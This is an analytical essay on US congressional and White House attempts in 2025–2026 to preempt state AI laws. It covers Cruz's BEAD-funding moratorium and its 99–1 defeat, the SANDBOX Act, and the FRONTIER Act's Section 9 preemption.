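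Part of this argument is weak, because subsection (p) withheld money only from states that violated (q), and (q) bound only states receiving newly committed money. If Utah had refused the new funds, (q) would not have bound it, and it could fairly have certified compliance. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress acknowledged that a state could certify on this basis but warned that NTIA might reject the certification.

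The deobligation clause was a more serious problem for Cruz. In *The AI Moratorium*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that the clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all the original funds. A state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, even by mistake, could therefore lose its whole BEAD award. States that refused the new money also faced some risk, because NTIA could take back their original funds for another reason, such as poor performance, and any money it then recommitted would carry the condition.

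The Commerce Department had given states reason to worry about this. On June 9 NTIA issued new rules that required every state to rework its plans, and the department revoked final approvals it had given to three states. States would have struggled to challenge such decisions. The BEAD statute requires the reviewing court to uphold NTIA's decisions unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, according to McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", though an optional program could do that only if every state joined.

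Texas, Cruz's own state, had the largest BEAD allocation, at $3.3 billion. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law due to take effect in 2026, and The Texas Tribune reported that the law would probably jeopardize the state's access to the new fund. John Cornyn, the other Texas senator, worried about what would happen to the law. State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" and said it would stop Texas from enforcing protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Cruz's committee said that tech-neutral laws on such material would be safe. But the June 5 text had dropped the House's exception for laws with criminal penalties, which would have protected many of those laws more clearly.

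The money looks like a poor offer for states that wanted to keep their AI laws. If NTIA had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Texas would have received less than $40 million and Utah less than $4 million. In return, either state would have had to suspend its AI laws for ten years and risk far more money if it later broke the agreement.

### The parliamentarian's rulings

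The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, first cleared the provision on Saturday, June 21. Axios (2025) reported that the $25 million for bulk contracts helped, as did a budget office estimate that parts of the section would have a small effect on spending.

Within days the Senate parliamentarian reopened her review. Cantwell said Republicans had to rewrite the text, and Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that the problem was uncertainty about which funds the condition covered. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called the reopening "unusual but wonderful". Cruz's spokesperson declined to discuss private consultations and accused Democrats of trying to "wishcast in public".

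On June 27 the parliamentarian approved the provision again, provided that its conditions "only apply to the new $500 million". Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports that Senate Democrats released that wording. Cruz welcomed the ruling and said, "The issue is settled." The ruling approved the policy he described, but the parliamentarian's insistence on a limit suggests that the June 25 text had not clearly set one. Weiner had observed that a simple cross-reference to the new funds would have been enough.

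The text released that day added such cross-references, and the Center for American Progress accepted that they resolved nearly all of its concerns. The remaining risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), was that a state that took the new money and broke the pause could lose its original award. Cantwell now argued that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless it accepted some of the new money. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong". The text did not explicitly give Lutnick that power, so her argument depended on how far he would stretch his authority over the plans.

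### The constitutional difference

The House ban and Cruz's condition would have faced different tests in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. An article in the online law and policy journal Just Security argued that a ban on state AI laws without any federal rules was "likely unconstitutional" for the same reason. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, disagreed, arguing that preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea but within Congress's power.

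The disagreement is over whether such a ban commands states or protects private companies. The Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as a prohibition on states, but *Murphy* left it in place because it in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. Supporters of the House ban could have defended it in the same way.

That defense would have caused trouble under the Byrd rule. Bullock and Arnold thought AI companies could probably sue to enforce the Senate text too, because (q) was worded as a prohibition and did not make loss of funds the only penalty. Courts could then have blocked the AI laws of a state that had taken the money, even if NTIA did nothing. Bullock and Arnold argued that a right to sue for companies outside the grant agreement could not be a necessary condition of the grant, and that this flaw remained on June 30.

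A funding condition avoids most of the *Murphy* problem because a state can decline the offer. Congress must still state the condition clearly, relate it to the purpose of the spending and avoid coercing states. The Supreme Court found coercion in 2012, when Congress threatened states with the loss of more than 10% of their budgets. McGrail, analyzing a later attempt to attach AI conditions to about half of the BEAD money, estimated that the most exposed states would lose only 2 to 3% of a year's spending. Threatening the full awards would have put more money at risk. Cochrane and Fitzhenry doubted that a state's consent would be voluntary if Commerce could take back money the state was already relying on. After the June 27 changes, which made the terms clearer and protected states that refused, Cruz's condition was legally stronger than the House ban.

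### Republican opposition and the Blackburn-Cruz deal

Cruz's more immediate problem was opposition within his own party. Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed the provision, and the first three signed a letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to remove it, according to Axios (2025) and The Texas Tribune. Hawley objected to more than the drafting, saying, "Why are we doing this at all? I want to regulate." The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, told Republican senators in a memo quoted by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester that Congress did not yet fully understand the implications of a ten-year ban. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter opposing the provision.

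If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the provision, opponents needed four Republicans, and four had publicly objected to it. Losing Blackburn, one of the four, would have left them with 50 votes, one short. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz.

The deal cut the pause to five years. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), kept the exception for generally applicable laws and gave examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". These laws were exempt only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The amendment also replaced an "and" with an "or", so a general fraud law no longer had to promote AI deployment to be exempt.

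R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, saying the new language "clarifies what was already true". If so, Blackburn had gained little beyond the shorter term. The named subjects were only examples of generally applicable laws, so a child safety law written for AI chatbots might not have qualified. Under the burden test, a company could also argue that any law aimed at AI burdened it disproportionately. The rule on voice-cloning tools in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, falls mainly on AI.

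In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell argued more broadly that social media companies would invoke the burden test against lawsuits over harm to children, and that states and parents would have to prove the burden was not undue. She overstated the second point, because the amendment did not assign the burden of proof to anyone. But her prediction of litigation was sound, because the amendment did not define an undue burden.

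Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after striking it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. On Monday night she joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the whole section. In a statement quoted in Hendrix's (2025) *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". As in May, she wanted Congress to pass its own protections before blocking state ones.

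### The 99–1 vote

Cruz still called up the compromise early on July 1. He told the Senate that Trump had called it "terrific" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. The known positions suggest a closer vote. With Hawley, Paul and Johnson opposed, Cruz could have counted on at most 50 Republicans and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, unless the deal had won over others.

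He blamed "outside interests" for the collapse, naming China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others. He left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the section, including the $500 million. Cruz voted with the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced that he would not seek reelection, cast the only vote against.

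Hung (2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a federal moratorium. The Senate did reject this provision, but the margin is weak evidence of how many senators opposed suspending state AI laws. Cruz had already given up, so a senator who liked the idea would have gained nothing by voting to keep the section. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing it also made the budget bill easier for some conservatives to support. Even the Center for American Progress, which had fought the moratorium, later attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had to write it for reconciliation rather than to near-unanimous opposition in the Senate.

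The four Republicans who objected beforehand better indicate the strength of the opposition, because together with a united Democratic caucus they would have made a majority of 51 against the ten-year version. The House accepted the Senate's bill on July 3 by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day without the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy.

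## What Cruz, Obernolte and Guthrie proposed after the defeat

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate vote, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations, and released a broader framework for AI legislation. The bill would leave state AI laws in force. The framework called for overriding them, but Cruz did not say what a federal standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

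### How a company would get a SANDBOX waiver

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under supervision without following every rule that would normally apply. Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, a precedent cited in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run Cruz's version. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), sets out the process:

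1. The company lists each federal rule it wants OSTP to waive or modify and explains why. It also describes how its product would benefit consumers, make its own business more efficient, expand economic opportunity, create jobs or advance AI. Any one of these is enough.
2. The company describes the "reasonably foreseeable risks" of waiving each rule, how it would reduce them, and why the benefits outweigh them.
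3. Within 14 days, OSTP's director sends the application to the agencies that enforce those rules. Each agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If an agency misses the deadline, the director presumes that it does not object.
4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns. The director can overrule the agency.
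5. The company signs an agreement with the director and the agency on how it will limit the risks, and only then does the waiver take effect. The company must report any harm to consumers' health and safety within 72 hours.

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and not corrected the breach.

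Under the bill, an application must cover three kinds of risk: risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. "Economic damage" covers only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A lending program that wrongly refused someone a mortgage would not seem to cause any. The company would still have to disclose that risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but the agency must weigh the benefits against only the three named risks. Discrimination and loss of privacy would count in its decision only if they also amounted to an unfair practice or a danger to health.

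OSTP could also apply for waivers itself, which any company could later use. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that if an agency refused, OSTP could appeal and then decide its own appeal. Each year OSTP would recommend rules for Congress to repeal or amend permanently, which Congress could do by simple majorities in both chambers.

### Why the waivers would not reach state laws

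The bill allows waivers only of a "covered provision", which it defines as a federal agency's rule and related guidance. That definition excludes acts of Congress and state laws. Kraus reads the bill the same way.

Suppose a bank wanted relief from the federal requirement to tell applicants why it refused them credit, a requirement the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax. OSTP could waive the agency's rule but not the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also contains the requirement. The bank would also have to follow Colorado's law on automated decisions once it takes effect. The bill tells OSTP to accept joint applications with states that run similar programs, but each state would decide whether to relax its own rules.

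J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that companies with "untested, unsafe AI tools" could get "hall passes" from rules that protect the public. In his opening statement at the September 10 hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, Cruz said that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that people using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". That cannot be literally true of a company with a waiver, because a waiver excuses it from a rule that binds its competitors. His claim is more accurate about lawsuits, because the bill preserves consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages. Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, also note that companies could still face civil and criminal liability.

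Cruz also said that judges were already applying consumer protection, contract and negligence law to AI. The states make much of that law, so his defense of the sandbox relied partly on it. Suspending AI-specific state laws as well would leave the public with less protection than he implied.

Yet one of the five parts of Cruz's framework was to prevent a "patchwork of burdensome AI regulation", including "often-conflicting state AI regulations". Only enacted laws can conflict in practice, so he presumably wanted to override existing laws too. Later that month he called for "one clear federal standard" and cited Congress's power over interstate commerce, MeriTalk reported. He also vowed to revive the ten-year moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

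Blackburn defended the states at the hearing where Cruz presented his plan. She said they had acted "because Congress has proven incapable of passing legislation" to protect creative work.

### The defense bill and the White House

Republicans tried again in November 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. The Byrd rule does not apply to that bill, so they no longer had to present the moratorium as a spending measure, but they needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

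Those votes were likely to be hard to win. On November 26, Representative Doris Matsui and other members wrote to the leaders of both chambers opposing any return of a "sweeping moratorium" on enforcement (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). The attempt failed. Quinlan and the letter describe the proposal as a ban on enforcement, like the House text, so it would have suspended existing laws.

President Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed federal agencies to curb state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation", as Kraus quotes it. A president cannot suspend a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and on conditions attached to federal money, including BEAD funds. Existing laws were the likely targets, because the government generally cannot sue over a law that a state has not passed. The order does not seem to have deterred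 state legislators. Six months later, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Manatt, lists seven priorities, the last of which is a federal framework that preempts "cumbersome" state AI laws. The White House asked Congress to preempt laws that "impose undue burdens" and to keep states from regulating AI where it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmakers Respond to Trump's Proposed National AI Framework*. States would keep their traditional police powers over matters such as public safety and fraud.

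A test based on burden makes no exception for laws already in force. It also leaves burden undefined, as the Blackburn-Cruz compromise did. House Republican leaders, including Guthrie, promised to act on the framework, but they would still have to decide which state laws were unduly burdensome or leave that to the courts.

### Obernolte's draft with Lori Trahan

Meanwhile, Obernolte worked on a bill with Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had attacked the moratorium in 2025. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal rules for AI developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. The preemption had already brought Trahan "significant pushback", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

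Section 121 of the draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, a far narrower scope than that of the 2025 House text, which also covered the use of AI and automated decisions generally. Colorado's law on how companies use AI in hiring and lending would have had a good claim to survive, but California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, would not. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), a digest of news coverage, cites a Roll Call report that Trahan's office listed AB 2013 and part of AB 1008, a California privacy law, among the laws the draft would preempt.

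Commentators disagreed about how the draft would affect two more important laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws, while the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained that the draft traded away existing laws.

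The phrase "specifically regulating the development" supports arguments both for and against preempting SB 53. The law applies only to companies that develop frontier models, and a safety framework covers how they build and test those models, which favors preemption. But a company can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing documents and filing reports, without changing how it trains a model, so a court could reasonably find that the law regulates disclosure rather than development.

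The sponsors' argument for the draft did little to reassure California and New York. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" on frontier AI but argued that the risks "don't stop at state lines". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, thought the proposed federal rules did not justify preventing states from passing their own safeguards.

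### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced part of the draft as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the preemption after hearing from interested groups, according to a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases.

The bill would create the federal standard that the 2025 moratorium lacked. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest would need continuing assessment by a federally licensed outside organization. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that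 posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

In return, Section 9 of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restricts the states in three areas:

- what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks;
- reports by developers to government about safety incidents.

In these areas, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws, rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for a state's own use of AI.

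Most of the laws that the House moratorium threatened would be unaffected. AB 2013, Colorado's law on automated decisions and Tennessee's ELVIS Act do not concern catastrophic risk, so they fall outside the three areas and would not need an exception.

The bill's effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends largely on what "new" means. If it means "enacted after this bill", both laws would survive. If it means "additional to the federal requirements", both would lose any main provisions that require more than the federal act does.

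The sponsors evidently intended the second meaning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they are targeting. The sponsors also promised developers what Trahan called "a single, clear national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. A company would not have a single standard if it still had to follow three state laws.

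The text supports them less clearly. The word "enforce" suggests that the ban covers existing laws, although legislators often write "adopt or enforce" as a stock phrase. But the main ban also contains the word "new", which the drafters seem to have added on purpose, since one of the exceptions in Section 9 refers only to "substantive obligations". They did not say after what date an obligation counts as new. California would therefore have a reasonable argument that it could keep enforcing SB 53, and judges who put a statute's wording above its sponsors' explanations might accept it. The sponsors could settle the question by deleting "new".

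Even on the broader reading, SB 53's ban on retaliating against employees who report dangers would probably survive, because Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their staff.

Section 9's ban also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Those duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. The sponsors describe the preemption as matching what the act regulates, which is accurate for the subjects it covers but not for the companies. If a model below that threshold turned out to be dangerous, a state could not write new reporting rules for its developer, even though the federal act would impose none.

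The second is timing. The ban in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. If the ban covers SB 53, there could be a year in which neither California nor the federal government could make a company publish one. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". The ban covers few laws, but it has no end date, whereas the June draft had a limit of three years and the House moratorium ten.

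In exchange, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal safety reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The 2025 moratorium would have taken enforcement powers from states without giving them any new ones.

The House sent the bill to Guthrie's committee and to the Science Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

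### The Senate talks and the change of control

Cruz pursued a separate Senate bill in talks with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that in September 2026 the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

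This was a considerable change from 2025, when Cruz offered states broadband money and no federal AI rules. Colorado dropped a duty of care, among other requirements, from its law in May 2026, so the federal standard that would replace state laws might be stricter than Colorado's on this point.

The negotiators disagreed over how far to go on safety. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) expected a "rocky road" but still considered their bill the most likely route to legislation that year. By late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI measure before the November elections, except perhaps a modest one on electricity costs.

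Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which will end Cruz's and Guthrie's chairmanships. Bills that Congress has not passed by then, including the SANDBOX Act and H.R. 9925, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cantwell and Pallone, the senior Democrats on the two committees during the 2025 dispute, fought the moratorium.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The future of SB 53 and the RAISE Act may depend on whether the full text keeps the word "new" in Section 9.

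Democrats will not be able to enact a federal standard alone. Republicans will still be able to block most Senate bills with 41 votes, and Trump, who has asked Congress to override state laws, can veto a bill that preserves them.
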